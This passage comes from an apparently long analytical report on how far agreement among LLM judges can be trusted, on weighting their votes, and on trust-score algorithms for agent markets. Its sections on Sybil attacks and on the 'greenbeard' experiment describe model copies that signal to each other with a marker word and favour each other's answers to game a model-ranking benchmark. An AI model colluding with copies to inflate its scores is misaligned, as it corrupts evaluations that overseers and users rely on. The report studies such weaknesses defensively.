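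Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. With independent judges of the same accuracy, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

Ambiguity in the pairs may explain some of the judges' shared errors, but it cannot explain most of the result. The "correct" label was sometimes only the most popular one, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong were among the third of pairs that people disagreed on most, so some of those errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Ten human labels per pair, drawn from the same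 data, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 votes across the three sentence datasets that Kohli tested.

The result barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the sampling more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Picking judges from different developers did not help much. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel.

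Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce products. Error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. By the 1/ρ rule, any number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes if they came from one family and 2.9 if they came from separate families. Using different families therefore helps, but the judges' errors are still far from independent.

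*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 effective votes from ten judges on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two responses. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three datasets of sentences that Kohli used and found about two effective votes.

| Panel | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
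| 9 judges, Kohli | Sentence pairs, main test | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 9 judges, Kohli | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 10 judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 configurations, *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 judges, Li and colleagues | Three sentence datasets | 0.43–0.49 (implied by the formula) | 2.0–2.2 |

The two RewardBench panels differ by a factor of almost two, so an auditor has no standard figure to apply to an untested panel. But all of these panels were worth fewer than four votes.

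### Which wrong answer the models choose

Kohli's correlation measures whether two judges fail on the same question, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. This matters when there are many possible wrong answers. Ten models that give the same wrong answer outvote the right one, which would have a good chance of winning if their wrong answers were all different.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using over 350 models. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

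Models agreeing on errors more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence of shared habits, because a well-written test question has one tempting wrong answer that also attracts people. Comparisons between pairs of models are better evidence. In the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture.

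More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company. This is a problem for anyone assembling a panel, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. Accurate models may share errors partly because the few questions they still get wrong are ones that mislead everyone or have a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible explanations for confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share, though that comparison covers only 46 questions.

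The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes.

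### What more samples from one model add

Copies of a model need separate treatment, because the variation between them comes mainly from random sampling. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of samples and another in 30%. A majority vote of 25 samples is right 98% of the time on the first question and 2% of the time on the second. Voting removes most of the random errors on the first question but makes the answer to the second almost always wrong, so average accuracy across the two stays at 50%.

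With enough samples, a vote always returns the model's most common answer. The vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) also notes. Bay and Yearick distinguish this limit from the 1/ρ ceiling. For samples from one model, 1/ρ limits how precisely repeated runs can measure the model's accuracy on a benchmark, but it does not indicate how often the vote will pick the right answer.

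On hard questions, the most common answer is often wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to a later summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another. A fall from 10% to zero counts the same as a fall from 45% to zero, so overall accuracy may not have dropped. But if 60 of the 64 samples agree on one of these questions, a user has good reason to trust an answer that is wrong.

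Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They drew 15 samples per question, in addition to the model's default answer, from nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but the number of errors repeated in every sample stayed about the same or rose slightly. Using a larger model therefore doesn't make agreement between copies any safer to rely on in this respect, and comparing copies misses a larger share of the errors that remain.

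Error detectors that look for disagreement between samples fail when a model repeats the same error in every sample. On science questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one such detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on repeated errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A second, different model is likely to expose an error that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one Qwen model repeated an error in every sample, and found that a larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of them. That figure counts all of these questions, including those the Llama model got right. If the second model also gets a question wrong, its error may well be the same one. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement when they counted only questions that both models got wrong, though their questions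 came with a short list of options, while the models in Tan and colleagues' study wrote their own answers.

Reasoning before answering makes copies of the same model more alike when they are wrong. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing their weights. On GPQA-Diamond, the chance that two wrong samples from the smaller model matched rose from 65% to 77% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Reasoning also cut the share of questions that the model got mostly wrong by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on a standard set of mathematics problems, voting over eight samples recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

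If 20 endorsements come from 20 copies of the same model, an auditor should treat them as one opinion, measured with greater or lesser precision, unless the copies worked from different evidence.

### Whether better aggregation recovers the lost accuracy

A majority vote ignores who voted for what, so a rule that uses this information might recover some of the accuracy lost to correlated votes. Kohli tested established rules of this kind. One, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone. Another gives more weight to judges that were more accurate on questions with known answers. The best result came from Dawid–Skene, which raised accuracy on one dataset from 88.7% to 89.5%. Independent votes would have been 7.6 points more accurate than the real ones on that dataset, so the method closed about 11% of the gap. On the main test, Dawid–Skene did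 worse than a plain majority vote.

Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations themselves. These closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from a group that has only about 2.2.

This conclusion does not hold in general, because n_eff describes a panel in which every vote counts equally. Suppose seven of nine judges always agree, and the other two are independent of them and of each other. Of the 36 pairs, 21 have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average correlation ρ is 0.58 and n_eff is 1.6. A rule that counts the seven as one voter gets three independent votes. Reweighting can therefore help a lot when correlation is concentrated in a few clusters. It can help much less when most pairs of judges are about equally correlated, and Kohli's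 panel is closer to this case.

Two methods that model the dependence directly have larger reported gains, but Kohli tested neither. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both the quality of a text and other features that sway several judges at once, such as its length. It looks for patterns of variation that many judges share, takes the strongest as quality and discounts the others. It had the smallest average error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error, from one of these datasets, is relative to majority voting, which suits numerical scores badly. A simple average was already much better than majority voting on that dataset, and CARE improved on the simple average by 9%.

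The assumption that the strongest shared pattern is quality could also fail. If the judges mainly share a preference for long answers, the method will measure length instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics in which neighbouring particles influence one another. With votes J₁, J₂ and so on, each 1 for yes and 0 for no, their rule calculates

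log-odds of yes = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Each aⱼ is an ordinary weight for a single judge. Each bⱼₖ measures how much more two judges tend to say yes together when the true answer is yes than when it is no. If the judges depend on one another equally in both cases, every bⱼₖ is zero and a weighted vote is the best rule.

The extra terms can carry information that no weighted vote uses. For example, judges might each say yes half the time, whatever the truth, but nearly all vote the same way (yes or no) when the true answer is yes and split when it is no. A single vote is then uninformative and the majority does no better than chance, but near-unanimity in either direction shows that the answer is yes.

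With six judges, the method was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80% for a majority vote. It scored 79% versus 69% on toxic comments and 68% versus 60% on faulty summaries. It learned from 1,000 to 3,000 examples without seeing the correct answers.

Neither paper reports how accurate independent judges would have been, but a lower limit on the share of the gap closed is easy to calculate. Independent votes cannot be right more than 100% of the time, so the gap on the first task was at most 20 points, and a gain of ten points closed at least half of it. The same calculation gives at least 32% for toxic comments and 20% for summaries. For CARE, it gives lower limits of 11% to 54% across six classification and preference datasets, using the better of its two variants on each. These figures assume that independent votes would have been more accurate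 than the real ones.

These gains are larger than Kohli's 11%, but the experiments used different judges and mostly different data. CARE's judges had at most 14 billion parameters and left plenty of room for improvement. Its two variants also perform very differently. On one preference dataset, one was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for the majority vote. Both papers mainly compare their methods with other ways of combining votes. These comparisons leave out the best single judge, which beat every stable method on three of Kohli's four datasets. Li and colleagues have published the votes of 32 judges on Kohli's three sentence datasets, so someone could settle much of this dispute with little extra work. Until then, an auditor who knows the answers to a few hundred questions should hold some of them back and use them to test a plain majority vote, the best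 single judge and a dependence model.

### When a mixed panel does worse than one good model

A panel of judges with different accuracies can do worse than its best member, even when their errors are independent. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, all independently. A majority vote is then right 86.8% of the time. Adding two more 70% judges raises this to 89.0%, which is still below the best judge alone. Correlated errors usually lower the panel's accuracy further.

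A similar problem arises when a model merges several written answers into one. In the original Mixture-of-Agents design, the answers come from different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Wenzhe Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with Self-MoA, which draws all the answers from the single best model. Self-MoA often did better, because the weaker models in a mixture lowered the average quality of the answers.

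The best model's advantage comes from its accuracy, not from copies giving better evidence than different models. Sampling it repeatedly does not remove its consistent errors. Mixing models sometimes helps, as in *SynthAVE*, where a panel of 21 configurations beat every one of its members.

A panel is also useful to someone who does not know which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on the next.

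### What the effective number leaves out

The same votes can have different effective numbers, depending on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues scored their 32 judges in three ways on data with 100 human labels per item. When errors were counted against the most common human label, the judges were worth about two votes. For reproducing how people's labels were divided, such as 60% to 30% to 10%, they were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. A third measure, of how varied the judges' deviations from people were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. A vendor could quote a high figure on this third measure for a panel that is no better than others at finding the right answer.

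Kohli suggests caution when n_eff is less than half the number of judges, but n_eff itself is a better guide than this ratio, which falls as a panel grows even though n_eff rises. With a correlation of 0.1, five judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent votes and pass Kohli's test, while 20 judges are equivalent to 6.9 and fail it.

n_eff also does not determine how often the majority is right. In the following three groups, every voter is right 70% of the time. Voters in the first two groups copy a leader who is also right 70% of the time. The third is the earlier group with shared traps, in which a fifth of the questions mislead everyone.

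| Source of correlation | ρ | Ceiling on effective votes | Majority right in a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter copies the leader a quarter of the time | 0.06 | 16 | almost 100% |
| Each voter copies the leader half the time | 0.25 | 4 | 70% |
| Misleading questions | 0.43 | 2.3 | 80% |

The second group has more effective votes than the third, but its majority is wrong more often. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies half the time is right only 35% of the time, so the majority in a large group repeats the leader's error. A voter who copies a quarter of the time is still right 52.5% of the time, so the majority in a large enough group overrules the leader. A small change in how much agents copy can therefore determine whether a group corrects its leader's mistakes or repeats them.

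The errors marked to estimate n_eff also show how often the majority is wrong and how often the models are wrong when they all agree. The second rate is the one to report alongside a unanimous endorsement.

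## Turning endorsements into trust scores

A forum or register with thousands of agents has to condense their endorsements into a number that programs can sort by. The simplest rules count endorsements or average them. More complex rules give an endorsement more weight when the endorser is trusted. This weighting can stop unknown agents from voting themselves to the top of the ranking, but it can also multiply the effect of one bad endorsement.

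### Counts and averages

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina's *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* describes an eBay system in which a member's reputation is the sum of their ratings over the past six months. This favors sellers with many ratings, so a seller with 1,000 good ratings and 100 bad ones scores 900, ahead of a seller with 800 good ratings and no bad ones.

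An average corrects this but is unreliable for newcomers. An agent that succeeded in its only job has a perfect record and outranks one that succeeded in 95 jobs out of 100. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. The newcomer then scores 2 out of 3, or 67%, and the veteran 96 out of 102, or 94%.

Neither rule depends on who is endorsing. If ten customers rate an agent 40 out of 100 and its owner adds 90 accounts that each give it 100, the average rises from 40 to 94. These accounts are Sybil identities, which one party controls but presents as separate. *AgentValve* notes that the attack costs only cents on live registers. Copies of one model can distort a score in the same way without anyone intending to cheat.

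### Weighting an endorsement by the endorser's own score

EigenTrust, which Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks, starts from each agent's own experience. Let s_ij be the number of good dealings that agent i has had with agent j, minus the number of bad ones. Negative totals count as zero. Dividing by i's total gives the share of i's trust that goes to j:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) ÷ Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

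Each agent's shares add up to 1, so no agent gains influence by giving very high scores. But the shares no longer distinguish a provider that treated agent i badly from one that i has never used. They are also relative, so an agent that has dealt with only one provider gives that provider all its trust, even if the provider is mediocre.

Agent i can now ask the agents it trusts about a stranger k and weight each answer by its trust in whoever gives it, which yields Σ_j c_ij c_jk. It can then ask the agents that those agents trust, and so on. If the network is well enough connected, every agent that continues in this way arrives at the same list of scores, t, in which

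t_j = Σ_i c_ij t_i, or in matrix form, t = Cᵀt.

An endorsement of j by i is worth i's score times the share of i's trust that goes to j. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by starting with equal scores and applying the rule repeatedly. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Trust can get stuck in a group whose members endorse only one another. The full formula prevents this by regularly sending some of it back to a chosen starting point:

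t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each agent, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of shares, in which row i shows how agent i divides its trust. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying it by t adds up what each agent receives.
- a is the restart probability, between 0 and 1.
- p shows how the restarts are divided among the agents, and also adds up to 1.

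The formula can be pictured as a walker moving from agent to agent. At each step, the walker follows one of the current agent's endorsements with probability 1 − a, and otherwise jumps to an agent drawn from p. An agent's trust score is the fraction of time the walker spends at that agent.

PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 for ranking web pages, uses the same formula. A page divides its weight equally among the pages it links to, and the restart is equally likely to land on any page. The usual value of a is 0.15. EigenTrust instead restarts only at trusted seeds, which are given trust from outside the system, such as a network's designers and earliest members. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust kept bad downloads low even when up to 70% of the agents conspired.

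### Two honest agents and two copies

Suppose A and B are honest agents, while X and Y are copies of one model that endorse only each other. B endorses A, and A splits its trust equally between B and X. With a = 0.15, the formula becomes four equations:

t_A = 0.85 t_B + 0.15 p_A
t_B = 0.85 × 0.5 t_A + 0.15 p_B
t_X = 0.85 × (0.5 t_A + t_Y) + 0.15 p_X
t_Y = 0.85 t_X + 0.15 p_Y

With an even restart, every p is 0.25. The first two equations then give A a score of 0.109 and B a score of 0.084, which leaves 81% of all trust to X and Y. Without any restart, the equations reduce to t_A = t_B and t_B = 0.5 t_A. Both hold only if t_A and t_B are zero, so the copies, X and Y, end up with all the trust.

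| Restart probability | Restart goes to | A endorses | Share held by X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | B and X equally | 100% |
| 0.15 | all four | B and X equally | 81% |
| 0.15 | A and B | B and X equally | 62% |
| 0.15 | A and B | B 90%, X 10% | 22% |
| 0.5 | A and B | B and X equally | 21% |
| 0.15 | all four | only B | 50% |
| 0.15 | A, B and X | only B | 33% |
| 0.15 | A and B | only B | 0% |

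X and Y receive three of the five endorsements, so a plain count would give them 60%. PageRank with an even restart does worse than counting here, and using trusted seeds also does slightly worse. The copies drop out of the ranking when A stops endorsing X and the restart never lands on them.

The damage from A's endorsement is so large because trust that reaches the copies keeps circulating between them. For any group whose members endorse only one another,

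group's share = its share of the restart + ((1 − a) ÷ a) × trust that outsiders give it

With a = 0.15, the multiplier is 5.7. When the restart goes to A and B, A's score is 0.217, and half of it, 0.109, goes to X. Multiplying that by 5.7 gives the 62% in the table. Even if A gave X only a tenth of its trust, the copies would hold 22% of the total. An auditor should therefore look first at the few endorsements that lead from trusted agents into tightly knit groups, rather than the many inside them.

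Honest agents can endorse an attacker without being careless. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust resists three natural attacks by coalitions but performs poorly against one in which two different kinds of malicious agents work together. For example, one attacker could earn honest endorsements by doing good work, then pass the trust on by endorsing a second attacker that does harm.

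### Who picks the seeds

Raising the restart probability to 0.5 cuts the copies' share from 62% to 21%. But it also makes the scores depend less on what agents have learned about one another and more on p, which gives whoever chooses p more power over the ranking.

The choice matters most for groups that no outsider endorses. The formula gives such a group exactly its share of the restart, whatever its members do. If the operator mistakenly includes X among three equal seeds, X and Y keep a third of all trust even after A withdraws its endorsement. A group of newcomers without a seed gets no trust until an outsider endorses it, whether or not its members are honest.

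An even restart doesn't require choosing seeds, but it rewards anyone who creates more accounts. If X and Y add six copies that endorse only within the group, the group's share of trust rises from 81% to 92% under an even restart. With A and B as the only seeds, it stays at 62%.

Kamvar and colleagues consider it essential that no seed belongs to a malicious group, so they suggest using very few seeds. A short list is easier to vet, but it gives more weight to each of the operator's choices. In their simulations, the seeds had above-average scores but rarely the highest ones. They left the problem of how to choose seeds well to later research.

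### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that, on a fixed network of endorsements, no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of endorsements, not on the agents' names. It is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its standing by creating false identities and endorsements among them.

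An attacker can create a fake copy of every agent in the network and of every endorsement between them. A symmetric rule scores the two networks identically, so the copy of the most trusted agent ties with the original for first place. Among symmetric rules, only a trivial one that ranks everyone equally gives the attacker no advantage.

PageRank with an even restart is symmetric, so the theorem applies to it. EigenTrust treats its seeds differently from everyone else, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it still isn't Sybil-proof. If X had no copy and endorsed nobody in the example, with A and B as seeds, EigenTrust would send X's trust back to the seeds, and X would hold 19%. Creating the copy, Y, raises X's own score to 33% and brings the pair's combined score to 62%.

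Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof when trust flows along paths from a chosen starting point. Roughly, trust must not grow as a path gets longer, and splitting a path among several identities must not increase the total. Scores can meet these conditions if each endorsement has a fixed capacity. If trust can reach a group of identities only through A's endorsement of X, the group's total can't exceed that endorsement's capacity, however many identities it contains. EigenTrust fails these conditions because trust circulates between X and Y and adds to their scores on every round.

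These results concern false identities and the endorsements between them, so they do not protect against an agent that earns real endorsements and then misbehaves. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose members do work for one another, and proposes a stronger set of minimal requirements for resisting attacks that especially benefit the attacker.

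### Language models that score one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applied the EigenTrust calculation to language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and a third picks the answer that better fits a written set of values, such as kindness. The judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. The researchers used thousands of these comparisons to estimate how often each judge would prefer each model. Those estimates fill the table C, and the resulting scores give more weight to judges that score well themselves.

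Kindness can't be checked against an answer key, so the researchers tested the method on 448 science questions from GPQA with known correct answers. Fifteen models answered the questions and chose between one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall tau of about 0.77 with the ranking by true accuracy, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order.

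This is good evidence that models' opinions of one another can reveal which are more accurate, but much weaker evidence that weighting the judges helped. *EigenBench* assumes that a model that does better on a trait is also a better judge of it. However, the GPQA scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076, while equal weights would have been 0.067 each. Compared with equal weights, the method moved less than 5% of the total weight from weaker judges to stronger ones. A plain average would probably have produced a similar ranking, but Chang and colleagues do not report one.

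The premise is plausible for science questions, since a model that knows the answer can recognise it. It may fail for other traits, and Chang and colleagues themselves doubt that plain-spoken models are better judges of plain speaking. A direct test would measure how often each judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one and compare this with the judge's own accuracy.

Another problem is that models with the same errors raise one another's scores, because a judge tends to prefer a model that shares its mistakes. The method ranked one Qwen model first when its true place was fourth, and correctly ranked another second, while Kimi K2 fell from third to eighth. Kimi K2, Grok 3 Mini and DeepSeek V3 were each the only model from their developer in the group, but Grok 3 Mini fell only two places and DeepSeek V3 kept its place. These cases are too few to show whether model family caused the difference.

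The researchers compared the models' judgments of kindness with those of seven people, some of whom co-wrote the study. On average, a person's scores were almost exactly as far from a model's (0.3130) as from another person's (0.3133). The researchers also showed how people can serve as seeds, using a restart that sends part of the trust to the models that human judges prefer. An operator can then set how much the final ranking depends on those judges.

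### The Greenbeard experiment

In evolutionary biology, the greenbeard effect describes a gene that gives its carriers a visible sign and makes them help others who have it. Chang and colleagues tested whether allied models could exploit *EigenBench* in the same way. They began with three ordinary personas of GPT-4.1 Mini, then added up to five identical "greenbeards", copies of the model told to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it.

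The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. Hiding the authors' names did not prevent this, because the sign was in the text.

Chang and colleagues add that the three original personas' scores were relatively unaffected, even when greenbeards were in the majority. They rescaled those scores to hold the group's average fixed, so the result shows that the three kept their positions relative to one another, but not whether they kept their share of the trust. The greenbeards also did not always obey the instruction to prefer their own kind, and Chang and colleagues expect that a greenbeard majority would dominate the ranking with a more forceful prompt.

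### Use and competence

Designers of agent markets disagree about what should count as an endorsement. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which separates how often agents call on one another from how well the jobs turn out. It runs a PageRank-style calculation on each kind of record, which gives agent j a usage score x_j and a competence score y_j, and combines them:

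r_j ∝ x_j^w × y_j^(1−w)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much usage matters. Multiplying the scores penalises an agent that is popular but bad. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, while two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5. The final step rescales the results to add up to 1.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove a loose limit on the share of usage that a group can gain by having its members call one another. With a restart probability of 0.15 spread evenly, a group that makes up 5% of the agents could still hold up to 86% of the usage score. The competence score is supposed to limit the group's ranking, and the proof for the combined ranking assumes that collusion leaves competence unchanged. But competence scores come from the callers' own reports, and members of a group can report that every job they did for one another went well. The proposal relies on signed reports,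 penalties and random audits of about 1–5% of the caller–provider links to deter false reports.

All the tests of AgentRank-UC are simulations, with 100 invented agents in the main set-up. In the first test, AgentRank-UC clearly beat a ranking by usage but did slightly worse than a ranking by competence alone. In the attack simulation, the false identities called one another often, but their recorded successes reflected their actual mediocre ability. The simulation therefore tested inflated usage but not false reports of success, which would be the more obvious attack.

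### Payments from reputable accounts

TraceRank, which Shi and Joo (2025) propose in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, counts payments as endorsements. It gives some accounts a seed score based on outside evidence, such as their trading record. A service's score is its seed score plus a fraction of its payers' average score, weighted toward larger and more recent payments. Ten thousand new wallets with no seed score therefore add nothing to the score of a service they pay.

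Because the formula takes an average, a service whose only customer is highly reputable scores as well as one with 50 such customers. Payments from worthless accounts lower the average, so an attacker could use them against a competitor. The formula weights each payment by the logarithm of one plus its dollar value, which favours many small payments over a few large ones. Suppose 50 equally reputable customers each pay a service $100, for a total of $5,000. An attacker could halve what the service gains from them with about 23,000 one-cent payments from worthless accounts, or $232 before fees. Shi and Joo do not test the method on data, so how it would perform in a real market is unknown.

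### Reputation by topic

An agent that is reliable on tax law may be unreliable on medicine. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) therefore gives each agent a list of numbers that represents its reputation across topics. When agents interact, trust passes between them mainly in the topics of that interaction, so an attacker with a reputation in finance can't easily raise its reputation in medicine by calling medical agents.

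In a synthetic test with 50 agents, none of four attacks reduced the precision of search results by more than four percentage points. The most damaging attack, by a ring of two medical agents targeting other medical agents, lowered precision from 78% to 74%. The test used only ten queries with five results each, so that drop amounts to two results. Precision measured only whether the results came from the right field. A dishonest medical agent would count as a correct result for a medical question, so stable precision doesn't show that the attackers stayed out of the results.

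### Paths from a buyer's own providers

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) avoids choosing seeds centrally by starting from the providers each buyer already pays. Suppose a buyer who pays a translation service now needs a search service, and another customer of the translation service already pays for one. Anduin rates that search service by how much trust can flow to it from the buyer along such paths, with each payment limiting the flow. Each buyer gets a personal ranking, so the same provider can score high for one buyer and low for another.

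In the version that performed best, a fake provider's score cannot exceed the amount its owner has spent at providers that the buyer already uses, however many identities the owner creates. This guarantee holds only if the owner controls none of the buyer's current providers and no honest customer in the network has paid the fake provider. It therefore does not cover a provider that serves some customers well and cheats others.

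The study used 66 million real payments made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services one request at a time, but the attackers were simulated. It tested the rankings on 813 buyers that later paid an established provider for the first time.

| Attacker's goal | Cost if rated by number of shared customers | Cost under Anduin |
|---|---|---|
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |
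| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |

Under Anduin, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total to rank first for all of them, compared with 0.9% when the ranking simply counted customers who share a provider with the buyer. Anduin was almost as accurate as the simple count, putting the provider that a buyer chose next in first place 22.8% of the time, compared with 23.2%.

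These costs are still low in absolute terms. The $8,259 comes to about $10 per buyer, so a fraud that earned more than that from each would be profitable. The attacker also receives services for the money it spends at honest providers, so its real loss may be smaller if it can use or resell them. The accuracy figure measures how well Anduin predicts buyers' choices, not whether those choices are good. Anduin can't rate anything for new buyers because they have no payment history.

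### Limiting the loss instead of ranking the agents

AgentValve also uses paths of limited capacity, but to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if there is a path with enough unused capacity. If honest agents have extended $10 on each of two links to an attacker's accounts, at most $20 is at risk at any time, even if the attacker creates thousands more accounts. The capacity used by a payment becomes available again after a good outcome but is permanently lost after a bad report. AgentValve limits the loss from a careless endorsement to the amount the endorser put behind it, whereas EigenTrust multiplies the endorsement.

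It still needs seeds to start, and its guarantee assumes they are honest. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on synthetic payments, with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

| Proposal | What counts as an endorsement | Where trust starts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRank-UC | Calls and reported results | All agents, or certified ones | Simulation |
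| TraceRank | Payments | Accounts with outside reputations | None reported |
| TrustFlow | Dealings on a topic | Agents' published content and outside signals | Synthetic test, 50 agents |
| Anduin | Payments by customers of the same providers | The buyer's own providers | Real payments, simulated attacks |
| AgentValve | Capacity that agents extend to others | Honest seeds | Ethereum-based network, simulated attacks |

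The cost of AgentValve's protection limits where it makes sense. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, while Ramji and colleagues found that the median x402 payment was one cent. Checking a typical agent purchase would cost at least four times as much as the service itself.

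## Testing whether early endorsements attract later ones

Agents can often see a score before they endorse anything. A shopping agent reads the number of reviews beside each product, and an agent on a forum sees the posts with the most upvotes first. This can create a feedback loop in which past endorsements influence later ones. A source may then lead only because its first few endorsers happened to choose it.

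A tester can't tell from the final scores whether early endorsements attracted later ones, because agents that follow quality and agents that follow one another can produce the same ranking. To distinguish the two, the tester has to run the same choice several times from the start and check whether the same sources rank highest each time.

### Endorsing in proportion to past endorsements

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of a feedback loop in which early endorsements attract later ones. Suppose two equally good sources, A and B, start with one endorsement each. Each new agent endorses one of them, with a probability equal to that source's share of the endorsements so far.

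The first new agent picks A half the time. If it does, A has two of the three endorsements, so the next agent picks A with probability 2/3. A therefore gets both new endorsements 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the time. B also gets both 1/3 of the time, and the two sources get one each in the remaining third. In general, after n new endorsements, every possible split has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, A's share is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100%, so half the time one of the two equal sources ends with more than three quarters of the endorsements.

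Within a single run, the shares soon settle because one more endorsement hardly changes a large total. An observer would see a stable leader and might well conclude that it is the better source.

The loop does much less damage if it starts late. If each source already has ten endorsements when agents begin to follow the counts, the chance that either source ends up with more than three quarters of the endorsements falls from 50% to about 2%.

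The problem remains even when agents can change their minds. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2025) studied voters who repeatedly copy a randomly chosen member of the group, while a few committed voters never change. With one committed voter on each side, every split of the vote is again equally likely. If three committed voters hold the right answer and two hold the wrong one, their formula implies that the majority of a large group will be right about 69% of the time. If each voter instead consulted only one committed voter, each would be right 60% of the time, and the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right. In simulations for *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), groups built around a few well-connected members had more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than groups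 whose members mostly copied their neighbours.

### Cascades among agents with good evidence

The agents in the urn model have no evidence of their own. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that agents with useful evidence and sound reasoning can also get stuck on a wrong choice through a cascade, in which later agents follow earlier ones and disregard their own evidence.

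Suppose agents choose in turn between two software tools, only one of which works. Each agent runs a private test that gives the right result 70% of the time. The agent also sees earlier agents' choices, but not their test results. It then picks the tool more likely to work, or flips a coin if both are equally likely to work.

- The first agent follows its own test.
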